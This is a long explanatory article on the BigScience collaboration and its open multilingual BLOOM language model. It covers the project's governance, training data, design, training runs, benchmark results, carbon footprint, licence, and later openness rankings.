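# Hugging Face, BigScience and the BLOOM language model: open science as an alternative to the AI companies

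## Why BigScience was set up and how it was run, 2020 to 2022

BigScience was a research collaboration that ran in 2021 and 2022 and built BLOOM, a large language model with 176 billion parameters that anyone could download. Hugging Face, a private company, coordinated the work. French public bodies supplied the supercomputer, and more than a thousand people from universities, companies and volunteer groups signed up to help. The founders wanted to show that researchers could build such a model openly, when nearly all large models came from a few rich companies that published little about how they made them.

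### Large language models in 2020

A language model estimates how probable a piece of text is. It reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, the model's technical paper, write the probability of a text of T tokens as a product with one factor per token:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Each factor is the model's estimate for the next token, given all the tokens before it. To generate text, a program picks a likely next token, appends it and repeats. Claire Gardent, a research professor at the French national research organisation CNRS who sat on BigScience's steering committee, explained the training in CNRS News' *Bigscience* (2022). The model predicts the next word of an existing text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real word. Backpropagation then adjusts the model's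 parameters, the numbers it learns, to reduce the error. These steps repeat until the predictions are reliable.

Researchers had found that language models tend to improve as they get larger. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and could attempt a new task from a written instruction and a few examples. VentureBeat (2022) reported that training a model of that size could cost up to millions of dollars, and cited an estimate that running GPT-3 on a single Amazon cloud machine would cost at least $87,000 a year.

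Money was one obstacle for researchers outside the companies, and access to the models was another. OpenAI kept GPT-3's parameters to itself and licensed the source code exclusively to Microsoft. Outside researchers could only send text to the model through OpenAI's interface and read the output. According to BigScience's *Introduction* to the project, many research questions were out of reach because outsiders had neither the training data nor the checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training). CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever* gives the example of a closed model that answers a question correctly. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the model worked out the answer or the answer was already in its training data. Most of the models were also trained mainly on English.

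The main exception was EleutherAI, a volunteer group that formed in July 2020 to build a public replica of GPT-3. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) write in *EleutherAI* that the group's early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group released a series of English models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Le Scao and colleagues write that EleutherAI was the only non-corporate group outside China developing large language models before BigScience.

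### The compute grant

Three French entrepreneurs founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016, and its first product was a chatbot app for teenagers. It later became a platform where people share machine-learning models and datasets, and it maintains Transformers, an open-source library for running models. (Nvidia agreed to buy the company in 2026.) Many researchers trusted Hugging Face, but it had far fewer resources than OpenAI. Douwe Kiela, its incoming head of research, told VentureBeat in January 2022 that competing directly with "the behemoths" was "not really feasible".

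Around the end of 2020, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face and its chief science officer, began talking to Stéphane Requena and Pierre-François Lavallée. Requena worked at GENCI, the agency that owns the French supercomputer Jean Zay, and Lavallée at IDRIS, the centre that runs it. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' own account of the project, the three discussed how Jean Zay's nearly 2,700 graphics processors (GPUs) could be used for AI research. They soon settled on a language model with about 100 billion parameters.

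In February 2021, according to BigScience's *Short history*, the founders applied for 5 million GPU hours. This was roughly a fifth of the machine's yearly capacity: the slides of Tunstall (2021) list 2,696 GPUs, which would deliver about 23.6 million hours a year if they ran day and night. The application gave openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's driving values. On 19 April 2021 the founders learned that they had the grant for the first half of the project. Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) estimates that the whole grant was worth €3 million.

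The agreement provided only computing time and help from the IDRIS staff, with no money for wages or for licensing texts.

The founders took physics as a precedent. No single laboratory can afford a particle accelerator, so physicists build one together and share it. The founders saw large language models in a similar way, as very expensive to train but useful to a whole field afterwards, and thought it wasteful for several companies to each train their own in private. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Ilić and colleagues, 2022) cites the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which brought together more than 10,000 scientists. Akiki and colleagues add the sequencing of the human genome, the moon landing and the detection of gravitational waves, all done by thousands of people in specialised subgroups. Unlike CERN, which is a permanent organisation with its own staff and a budget from its member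 states, BigScience was a one-year workshop that borrowed time on a computer it did not own.

### Working groups and decisions

The first members were academic laboratories, start-ups and some larger industrial groups, all French. After sending the application, they invited researchers from other countries. Once more than 200 people had joined, they chose to run the project as a research workshop, with shared tasks and a fixed end date.

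The organisers first proposed 10 working groups and let participants start others, which brought the total to 30. Separate groups worked on the model's architecture, on splitting text into tokens, and on the engineering of training across hundreds of processors. Several handled data, from legal governance to cleaning. Others worked on evaluation, privacy or the project's carbon footprint, and a few pursued side subjects such as biomedical and historical texts.

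BigScience set out its rules in a shared working document. Everyone who joined became an adviser by default, which required little more than reading a newsletter every two weeks. Participants who wanted to do more could add their names to a working group, and the keenest could volunteer to chair one. Chairs coordinated their group's work and reported to the other chairs. If nobody else in the group was active, they had to produce a minimal version of its task themselves. For the dataset group, that would have meant gathering Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

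BigScience made decisions by consensus. By Akiki and colleagues' definition, this meant that before moving ahead, a group had to address every concern from people whom the decision directly affected or who had relevant expertise. Most discussion took place in writing so that people in different time zones could take part, but the organisers found that subtle points still needed live meetings, which were hard to schedule across all continents. Wolf in particular also had the power to ask chairs to step down if they were doing too little, and BigScience warned would-be chairs to expect "a certain degree of arbitrariness".

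BigScience was only partly open. Its working documents were in an online folder that anyone could read by default, but discussion took place on Hugging Face's company Slack, an invitation-only chat service. Phang and colleagues call this a "substantial philosophical difference" from EleutherAI, where anyone could join and read nearly everything. They had an interest in the contrast, since they were presenting EleutherAI as the only major lab to work in public view, but the point is fair. BigScience also restricted membership to researchers and to professionals with expertise relevant to the project's social side, and told people who wanted to learn about AI to wait for its public events.

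### The ethical charter and the legal work

The participants also wrote an ethical charter that committed members to inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. The charter distinguished values that matter for their own sake from values that serve as means and can change over time. Working across disciplines, for example, was a means to inclusivity. The drafters assumed that people from dozens of countries would rank values differently, and borrowed the Confucian idea of harmony, in which differing parties coexist without having to become alike. Members had the right to object to any value they disagreed with.

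The ethical charter was slow to write. Akiki and colleagues report that discussions of what people cared about became emotional, and that few participants engaged until there was a first draft. The drafters used a questionnaire to ask members about the final version. This reached people who had no time for ethics meetings, but made the discussion less nuanced.

BigScience's ethical charter holds members accountable "as individual BigScience contributors" and as a group, but sets no penalty for a breach. In *Stronger Together*, Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023) concede that ethical charters in AI are often too vague to have any effect, but argue that a charter helps when it belongs to a specific project and is supported by licences and technical documentation that apply its values. They had worked on BigScience themselves, so this is partly a defence of their own method. In a week-long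 hackathon, 30 legal scholars studied the laws that bear on language models in different countries, and their work contributed to a "legal playbook" for researchers. The lawyers and ethicists also helped to create BLOOM's licence, which forbids certain uses.

### Who took part

The organisers wanted BigScience to reach beyond their own acquaintances. While the project's goals were still open, they approached grassroots organisations, digital-rights groups, national libraries and universities around the world, explained where each person's expertise would fit, and offered a video call. Most agreed to a call or referred them to a colleague. The organisers were wary of what scholars call helicopter research, in which a rich institution flies in, collects material about other people's languages and keeps control of the result. They therefore also tried to recruit chairs from varied backgrounds,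 and let groups pursue work that contributed nothing to the final model.

How far this succeeded depends on which count one uses, and the project's members and the press published several.

| Source | People | Countries | Whom the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, January 2022 | over 900 | none given | researchers |
| BigScience, ethical charter | over 900 | 50 | "researchers and communities" |
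| Jernite and colleagues, June 2022 | over 1,000 | 60 | participants |
| Hugging Face, July 2022 | over 1,000 | over 70 | researchers, from over 250 institutions |
| Akiki and colleagues, 2022 | over 1,200 | none given | everyone who registered |
| Akiki and colleagues, 2022 | 365 | 38 | people with a traceable contribution |

Only the last row's figures come with an explanation of how they were counted. The organisers looked for people who had contributed directly to something the project released. They found 365 and could identify where 308 of them lived, across 38 countries. The launch announcement's "70+ countries" is unexplained; it may include people who registered but did not contribute, or count nationality instead of residence. The lower figures better indicate who did the work, though 365 is probably a minimum, since people who contributed only in meetings may not have been counted.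 About three in ten of those who registered made a traceable contribution. The largest group of participants came from the United States, although the project started in France.

Interviews in *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (Ding, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) help to explain the gap. They were with leaders of BigScience and of two other volunteer projects, *The Turing Way* and a Mozilla working group on trustworthy AI. People typically discovered the projects through a well-known member or a sponsor's reputation, and BigScience added local data hackathons to reach people outside those circles. Many who joined just read and listened, and the leaders regarded this "lurking" as normal, a safe way to look around before contributing. Those who did contribute wanted to work on problems they could not work on in their jobs, to gain experience, or to have their names on papers. Newcomers could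 start on *The Turing Way*, a jointly written handbook, at any time, but BigScience had deadlines, and its openings depended on the stage the work had reached. All this is the leaders' view, and two of the paper's five authors, Christopher Akiki and Yacine Jernite, had also written the organisers' account of BigScience.

The organisers surveyed ordinary participants at the end, but only 24 replied, 2% of those registered. People who answer a closing survey are likely to be the ones who stayed and enjoyed themselves, so the complaints may be more informative than the praise. Almost 70% of respondents, or 16 or 17 people, said they would join a follow-up project. Respondents rated communication within their own group highly and communication between groups much lower. Those who joined late found it hard to find their way around so many channels and groups, and some respondents disliked the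 dominance of English in a multilingual project. Most of those who suggested changes wanted more steering, an earlier start or more funding.

### What the organisers would have changed

Akiki and colleagues report that BigScience never became a legal entity because setting one up would have taken too long. Staying informal also let engineers at technology companies join without sending a formal agreement up the management chain. But companies with cautious legal departments found it harder to let their employees take part, and BigScience could neither pay contributors nor buy anything. Most survey respondents were volunteers, so each piece of work depended on someone staying enthusiastic despite the deadlines of their regular job.

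The timetable caused further trouble. Jean Zay was available for a fixed period, so the training data had to be ready by a set date. Ideally, a project decides how to govern data before looking for sources, finds the sources before preparing the texts, and analyses the result before revising the rules. The groups instead did much of this work in parallel, "with more or less success".

The organisers also admit that they could have made a multilingual model with far fewer people. Some of the modelling groups, the engineers and a team to filter OSCAR, an existing collection of web text, would have been enough. They involved everyone else because they objected to the usual approach of "train first, ask questions later" and wanted lawyers, social scientists and speakers of many languages to shape the model before it was trained. BigScience was therefore large mainly because of its social aims,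 so its headcount is poor evidence of how many people it takes to train a large model.

Working by consensus made deadlines hard to meet, and when a decision or milestone was due, Hugging Face often used its own resources to get it done. The company employed two programme managers for BigScience, one full-time and one part-time. Ding and colleagues describe hired staff like these as a "core engine" that kept the project moving during working hours. Gardent told CNRS News that Hugging Face had done a significant part of the engineering. Akiki and colleagues think it "far from certain" that the project would have achieved what it did without the company's help, and advise anyone who tries something similar to put substantial resources into programme management from the start.

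## How BLOOM was built, trained and tested, 2021 to 2022

### The training text

BigScience's members assembled ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte text collection in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, to train BLOOM. BigScience wanted people who knew each language to choose the sources, whereas developers of large models usually start from a crawl of the web and keep whatever passes an automatic filter.

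BigScience began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and looked for fluent speakers of each. On the advice of language communities, it widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo family of African languages, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. After that, any group of three or more fluent speakers could add a language if they committed to selecting its sources and guiding how the engineers processed them. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes hackathons with local groups such as Masakhane, which brings together African researchers in language technology. Participants listed 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. They also proposed 456 websites, whose pages the engineers took from Common Crawl. Computer code came mainly from GitHub, but a processing bug limited it to files under the GPL family of licences.

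These chosen sources made up 62% of the final text, and the other 38% came from the web collection OSCAR. Laurençon and colleagues give two reasons for using OSCAR. Earlier models had relied heavily on web crawls, so a model trained without one would have been hard to compare with them. The chosen sources also fell about a third short of the amount of text needed for the compute budget. Part of the 62% was not hand-picked either, because much of the Chinese text came from WuDao, another web-based collection.

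BigScience defined good text as text "written by humans for humans", whatever its subject or grammar. The filters for OSCAR removed pages with too much repetition, too many symbols, too many words typical of pornographic spam, or too few of the function words that real sentences contain. Fluent speakers set the cutoffs for each of the 13 languages that BigScience took from OSCAR. The filters removed 5% of the Basque pages and 49% of the Bengali ones. A program also blanked out phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers, but Laurençon and colleagues concede that it missed some kinds of personal information. They also concede that it was nearly impossible to ask the people who wrote the crawled pages for consent.

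BigScience could publish only 223 of the 498 parts of ROOTS. Licences, privacy risks and agreements with the owners ruled out the rest, although BigScience had asked some owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission to train on their text. BigScience documented the parts and invited researchers who needed the whole collection to apply to join its analysis. Outsiders could therefore learn much more about BLOOM's training data than about GPT-3's, but they could not download all of it and repeat the training.

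The languages are also very unequal, as the sizes published by Le Scao and colleagues show:

| Language or group | Gigabytes | Share of ROOTS |
|---|---|---|
| English | 485.0 | 30.0% |
| Simplified Chinese | 261.0 | 16.2% |
| French | 208.2 | 12.9% |
| Spanish | 175.1 | 10.8% |
| 13 programming languages | 174.7 | 10.8% |
| Portuguese | 79.3 | 4.9% |
| Arabic | 74.9 | 4.6% |
| 21 Niger-Congo languages together | 0.4 | 0.03% |

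BLOOM was trained on 46 languages, but it had very little text to learn from in many of them. Nearly half of the languages belong to the last row, and Swahili alone accounts for more than half of that row's text. Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, less than many single books.

### The design

BLOOM is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. It is "decoder-only", meaning it processes text only from left to right, and has 70 layers. In each layer, 112 attention heads weigh how relevant every earlier token is to the current one and combine information from them, before a further network transforms the result. After the last layer, the model gives the probability that each of the roughly 250,000 tokens in its vocabulary comes next. BigScience built this vocabulary from ROOTS, whereas GPT-3's was built for English and breaks words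 in other languages into many small pieces.

The designers had enough computing time for only one full-size run, so they tested their choices on models with 1.3 billion parameters, less than 1% of BLOOM's size. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues trained most of these models on 112 billion tokens and averaged each one's accuracy over 27 English tasks, on which random guessing would average 33.3% (*What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, 2022).

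One test compared ways of representing word order. The winner was a method called ALiBi, which lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them:

adjusted score = score − m × distance

Each head has its own value of m, ranging in BLOOM from about 0.95 down to 0.004, so some heads attend mostly to neighbouring words while others attend to the whole passage. ALiBi scored 43.7%, against 41.7% for the method GPT-3 used and 41.2% for a model with no information about position.

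Training on many languages lowered performance in English. A model trained on 13 languages scored 38.6% on the English tasks, while one trained on the same number of tokens in English alone scored 41.7%. BigScience accepted the lower score because the project's purpose was to build a multilingual model. Le Scao and colleagues cite evidence that models start to behave differently above about 6.7 billion parameters, which casts some doubt on results from models with 1.3 billion.

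The designers then had to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more text. The scaling laws they had fitted pointed to 392 billion parameters and only 165 billion tokens. They judged this too little text for the rarer languages and aimed for 300 to 400 billion tokens, which limited the model to 160 to 200 billion parameters. They timed 20 possible layouts and picked a fast one with 176 billion parameters.

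### The failed trials and the final run

Before they had the newest processors, the engineers tried to train a model with 104 billion parameters on Jean Zay's older V100 GPUs. The loss, a measure of prediction error that should fall during training, kept jumping suddenly and not recovering. When the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, the run usually failed again later.

The engineers suspected that the number format had made the 104-billion-parameter trials unstable. The trials used float16, which stores each number in 16 bits and overflows above 65,504. The newer A100 GPUs support bfloat16, which also uses 16 bits but gives up precision to cover the same range as a 32-bit format. For the final run the engineers used bfloat16 for most calculations and 32 bits for the steps that needed more precision, and the instability went away. They also kept an extra normalisation step that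 had steadied the trials, although it had lowered accuracy in the small tests from 43.5% to 42.2%. Le Scao and colleagues think bfloat16 may have made this step unnecessary, so BLOOM may have lost a little accuracy needlessly.

BLOOM's parameters take up 329 gigabytes, and a full checkpoint, which also includes the training program's records for each parameter, takes 2.3 terabytes. An A100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model could not fit on one. According to BigScience (2022), one copy of the model occupied 48 GPUs, so the 384 GPUs held eight copies. The engineers split the work in three ways at once. In data parallelism, each copy processed a different slice of the text, and all the copies synchronised after every step. In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs within a copy held different layers and passed their results to the next. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs shared the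 arithmetic inside a single layer. At their fastest, the GPUs reached half of their theoretical peak speed, which was the engineers' target.

The training run lasted from 11 March to 6 July 2022 and used 1,082,990 GPU hours. One or two GPUs failed each week, but the system switched to spare machines automatically and saved a checkpoint every three hours, so little work was lost. A software bug and shortages of disk space stopped training for five to ten hours at a time. The training loss jumped only once and quickly recovered.

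### Too large for its training text?

A common estimate of the computing that a model needs is six operations per parameter per token. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and processed 366 billion tokens:

6 × (1.76 × 10¹¹) × (3.66 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ operations

BLOOM was trained on about two tokens per parameter, which was normal for the time. In March 2022, when BLOOM's training began, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) argued that such models were far too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The researchers had trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and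 had taken the same amount of computing.

With 20 tokens per parameter, the estimate becomes 6 × N × 20N = 120N², where N is the number of parameters. Setting this equal to BLOOM's 3.9 × 10²³ operations gives a model of about 57 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues estimated 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

BigScience did not have enough text to follow this advice. ROOTS holds about 341 billion tokens, so the smaller model would have had to train on the whole collection more than three times. When the new result appeared, the engineers extended the run by 25 billion tokens of repeated text.

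Given that limit, a large model was still a reasonable choice. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. If D cannot grow, increasing N still lowers the loss. A model with 20 tokens per parameter and one pass through ROOTS would have had 17 billion parameters and used about 9% of the computing, but the formula predicts that it would have been worse than BLOOM. The shortage of text left BigScience with a model about three times larger, and so more expensive to run, than the same computing could have paid for.

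The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also only a rule of thumb. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 replication attempt, cites later work in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers have since deliberately gone far above 20 because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to use.

### Test results

Le Scao and colleagues mostly tested BLOOM with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) or with one (one-shot). They used prompts that were written before the model's release and not adjusted to raise the scores. The results show roughly what a new user would have got in 2022, but not the best that BLOOM could do.

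In English, BLOOM was about level with the first version of GPT-3. On HELM, a benchmark that gave each model five worked examples per task, it ranked tenth of 28 models in accuracy. It was behind OpenAI's newer InstructGPT and OPT, a model of almost the same size that Meta released in May 2022. It was roughly level with J1-Grande, which had only 17 billion parameters. A likely reason for these results is that only 30% of BLOOM's training text was English.

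BLOOM's translation scores depended heavily on the prompt. The BLEU metric rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. From English to French, with no examples in the prompt, BLOOM scored from 7.9 to 22.0 depending only on how the request was worded. With one example, the prompt that had scored best without any reached 34.2 and another reached 36.4, compared with 43.8 for M2M-100, a model built for translation. BLOOM often translated well enough but then kept generating text. In a test on informal dialogues, its English-to-French output scored 5.7 as generated and 37.6 after the evaluators cut off the surplus text.

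On a wider set of languages, BLOOM often matched or beat a small version of M2M-100, but it almost completely failed to translate between Swahili and Yoruba, scoring 1.3 in one direction and 0.9 in the other. M2M-100 did hardly better, at 1.3 and 1.9. Yoruba seems to have been the main problem, since BLOOM scored 37.4 from Swahili into English, well above M2M-100's 30.4, but only 4.1 from Yoruba. Whether a language was among BLOOM's 46 training languages was a poor guide to how well the model could translate it. Yoruba was among them and Galician was not, yet BLOOM scored 33.8 from Galician into French, probably because Galician closely resembles Portuguese and Spanish.

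HumanEval tests whether a model can write short programs that work. BLOOM solved 15.5% of the problems at the first attempt, about the same as GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's Codex-12B, which had extra training on code, solved 28.8%.

BigScience also trained BLOOM further on tasks written as instructions, and called the result BLOOMZ. The training set, xP3, drew on 83 datasets in 46 languages and covered 16 kinds of task, such as translation, summarising and answering questions. The researchers tested BLOOMZ zero-shot on kinds of task left out of this training, such as choosing the right ending for a story or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BLOOM had scored close to random guessing on these, and BLOOMZ did much better. Performance levelled off after 1 to 6 billion tokens of the further training, less than 2% of what BLOOM had processed. BLOOMZ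 did not improve at programming, where it solved 12.1% of the HumanEval problems.

The tests for social bias were more limited. Given pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they expressed a stereotype, BLOOM chose the stereotyped one about half the time, which suggests little overall preference. But the test covered only English and French, and Le Scao and colleagues warn that it is weak evidence about BLOOM's other languages.

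### The carbon footprint

Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, multiplied the GPU hours by 400 watts, the rated maximum of each GPU, and got 433 megawatt-hours. At 57 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour on the French grid, that comes to about 25 tonnes. They also counted the manufacture of the hardware and the power that the machines, network and cooling draw even when no program is running. The BLOOM paper also included these sources but reached a much higher total.

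| Tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | Le Scao and colleagues | Luccioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Making the hardware | 11 | 11.2 |
| Electricity for the training computation | 25 | 24.7 |
| Idle power | 45 | 14.6 |
| Total | 81 | 50.5 |

The lower total has better support. Luccioni and colleagues measured idle power at 91 kilowatts, which gives almost exactly their figure over the 118 days they count for the run. The BLOOM paper does not show the calculation behind its 45 tonnes.

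The 25 tonnes is low because France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. OPT's training used less electricity than BLOOM's, 324 megawatt-hours, but emitted 70 tonnes because its grid was four times as carbon-intensive. GPT-3's training emitted about 500 tonnes. At the American average of 385 grams per kilowatt-hour, which *LLaMA* (2023) uses to compare models, BLOOM's 433 megawatt-hours would have produced 167 tonnes. The saving came from the computer's location, not from more efficient training. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates 220 tonnes for BLOOM because its general method assumes a different location and mix of electricity.

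The final run accounted for only part of the 3.46 million GPU hours BigScience used. Electricity for the 104-billion-parameter trials produced 15 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, and Luccioni and colleagues estimated the whole project's emissions at about 124 tonnes.

### The licence

Hugging Face announced BLOOM's release on 12 July 2022. The release included checkpoints, so that researchers could study how the model changed during training. BigScience put the source code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but wrote a new Responsible AI License for the weights. Anyone may use and modify the weights free of charge if they respect 13 restrictions, including a ban on using the model to give medical advice. The drafters based the restrictions on BLOOM's known limitations and the project's ethical charter. The licence also explicitly covers fine-tuned versions of BLOOM and models trained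 on its output.

The main objection is that a licence like this is not open source, because the Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition does not allow a licence to exclude any field of use. The restrictions also mostly affect users who were willing to obey them anyway, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Le Scao and colleagues call BLOOM "open-access" and reserve the term "open source" for the code. They argue that the model could do harm and that the restrictions balance unrestricted access with responsible use. Their position addresses the complaint about labelling, but not the objection that the developers of a public model should have no say over its use.

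## Who could use, study or repeat BLOOM, 2022 to 2026

From July 2022, anyone could download BLOOM's weights, but running the full model required several data-centre GPUs, and training a similar model required a supercomputer. How useful BLOOM was to researchers outside the companies therefore depended on what they wanted to do with it.

### Running the model

BLOOM stores each of its 176 billion parameters in 2 bytes, so the weights take up

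1.76 × 10¹¹ × 2 = 3.52 × 10¹¹ bytes = 352 gigabytes

(BigScience's own figure of 329 gigabytes probably counts a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes.) The weights fill four 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs and part of a fifth, and the model needs more memory for the text it is processing. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *Petals*, timed BLOOM on eight A100s. It generated about four tokens a second for one text and about 100 a second in total for 32 texts at once. A laboratory with such a machine could do serious work with BLOOM, but many researchers had no comparable hardware.

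Offloading was one cheap alternative. The program keeps the weights in a computer's ordinary memory and copies them to a single GPU layer by layer as it needs them. Borzunov and colleagues put the fastest version at 5.5 seconds per token, so a 100-token answer would take more than nine minutes.

The Petals system split BLOOM across volunteers' computers, each holding a few consecutive layers. The user's computer turned the prompt into lists of numbers and sent them to the machine with the first layers, which passed its results to the next machine. When the results came back from the last layer, the user's computer picked the next token and repeated the process. If a machine dropped out, the program found a replacement and sent it the earlier inputs.

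BLOOM would have needed a chain of 44 machines with 8-gigabyte gaming cards. Petals halved this to 22 by storing nearly all the weights in 8 bits instead of 16, and BLOOM's average accuracy on three benchmarks barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.3%. In a trial with 14 small servers across Europe and North America, Petals generated 0.83 tokens a second, or two minutes for the 100-token answer. That is slow for a chatbot, but more than four times as fast as the best offloading set-up in the same comparison.

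Petals depended on somebody keeping the machines running. By August 2025 the European Open Source AI Index, a ranking of AI models by openness from Radboud University in the Netherlands, listed the public Petals interface to BLOOMZ as paused. The weights were still free to download, but people without the hardware to run the model had lost one way of using it.

BigScience also released smaller BLOOM models, with between 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters. The largest of these takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on one good GPU. The smaller models were the practical choice for many users, though results from them may not hold for the full model.

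It is hard to tell how many people used any of them, because people who download weights can run them in private. A company that serves its model through an interface can count the requests. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) checked what ten developers disclosed about their main models. Only three developers, including BLOOMZ's, gave even a minimal account of the applications built on their models, and none of the ten published usage reports or said where their users were.

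Research on Hugging Face's platform in general suggests that BLOOM did not keep its audience. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that 1% of the platform's models accounted for 99% of downloads, and that users took up a new model in large numbers but soon left for a newer one.

### Research that needed an open model

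Some research needs only a model's answers, which a closed model's interface can provide. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022), for example, tested whether language models understand what a speaker implies without saying it, and included BLOOM at six sizes.

Even so, researchers who rely on an interface depend on the company to keep it running. Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023), in *Opening up ChatGPT*, report that OpenAI withdrew its programming model Codex with three days' notice, which left at least 100 research papers hard to reproduce. Nobody can withdraw BLOOM like this, so a researcher in 2026 can rerun a test from 2022 on exactly the same model.

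Other work requires the weights. Borzunov and colleagues point out that people who use a model only through an interface cannot change how it computes or see the numbers that pass between its layers. Their own project needed the weights to split BLOOM across volunteers' machines and measure how compression affected it.

Petals also let people adapt BLOOM. Retraining all the parameters would have taken almost 3 terabytes of GPU memory, but a user could train a small set of extra parameters on their own computer. The servers calculated how each error depended on the user's parameters and sent the result back. Their copy of BLOOM stayed fixed, so several people could train different sets of parameters using the same servers.

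Petals is weaker evidence for BLOOM in particular. Two of its eight authors worked at Hugging Face, and compression worked about as well on Meta's OPT, whose average score fell from 75.3% to 74.9%.

The study of BLOOM's carbon footprint relied on BigScience's records, which included measurements of a kind that companies rarely publish. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, call the study one of very few scientifically vetted sources on the energy used to train a large language model.

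CNRS gave the example in 2022 of checking whether a model had worked out an answer or the answer was already in its training text, but none of these studies did this. The check requires access to the training text, and BLOOM gave more access than nearly all its rivals. Among the ten models in the 2023 transparency index, only BLOOMZ and the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 earned points for letting outsiders search and download training data.

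### How BLOOM ranked for openness

In June 2023, Liesenfeld and colleagues made their first comparison, rating 15 would-be alternatives to ChatGPT as open, partly open or closed on each of 13 features, such as training data, code, documentation and licence. A BigScience project based on BLOOMZ and a related model, mT0, was one of the two most open.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse extended the comparison in 2024 to 40 text generators and 14 features. A model got one point for an open feature and half a point for a partly open one. The highest-scoring models were OLMo (from the American non-profit institute Ai2), BLOOMZ and AmberChat. In the final version of the ranking, OLMo had 12.5 points and BLOOMZ had 12. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral were all near the bottom.

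BigScience released BLOOM's training code and described its data in detail. Meta released scripts for running Llama 2 but none for training it, and described the data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". Dingemanse (2024) concluded that Llama 3.1 also had open weights but was closed in almost every other respect.

The European Open Source AI Index took over from this ranking, and BLOOMZ has stayed near the top:

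| Ranking | Models compared | Position of BLOOMZ | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liesenfeld and colleagues, June 2023 | 15 | top two | shared list with Open Assistant |
| Bommasani and colleagues, October 2023 | 10 | second | Llama 2 |
| Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024 | 40 | top three | OLMo |
| European Open Source AI Index, July 2025 | about 100 | third | OLMo 2 |
| European Open Source AI Index, August 2026 | over 120 | third | YuLan-Mini |

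Third place after four years is impressive, but the index gives most of its points for files and documents, which do not go out of date, and none for how well a model works. BLOOMZ falls short because it has no installable software package, its interface is paused and its licence has restrictions. The index's description of the training data as "made available" is also generous, because the public can download only part of ROOTS.

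For the Stanford-led transparency index, Bommasani and colleagues asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each model, covering the resources that went into it, the model itself, and its distribution and use. BLOOMZ scored 53, one point below Llama 2 and well above the average of 37. It got 21 of the 32 points for data, labour, computing and methods, the most of any model. It lost that lead on risks and measures to reduce them, where it got none of the 12 points and Llama 2 got seven.

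The score of 53 probably understates how much BigScience disclosed. BLOOMZ got one point out of seven for computing, even though BigScience had published BLOOM's hardware, energy use and emissions. The raters treated BLOOMZ as a new model and wanted figures for its additional training too. They applied their rules consistently, but a reader of the scores could easily conclude that BigScience had withheld information about computing, when it had been unusually open about it.

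Later editions of the index did not score BLOOM. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) instead scored StarCoder, a programming model from BigScience's successor BigCode. StarCoder came first with 85 points, including all 32 for the resources used to build the model.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, not including Hugging Face. The average score fell from 58 to 40, although new questions make the two years hard to compare. IBM scored 95. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged 30, so a company can evidently release a model's weights while revealing very little about how it made them.

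### Who could build another one

In *Open (for Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) make the best-known case against expecting much from openness. They argue that people have carried over the promises of open-source software to AI, where the conditions are different. A programmer can rebuild most open-source software on an ordinary computer, but AI models depend on resources that are "pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). On this view, publishing a model leaves those companies in control of who can make the next one. A later version, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, adds that talk of openness often distracts from this concentration while governments are deciding policy.

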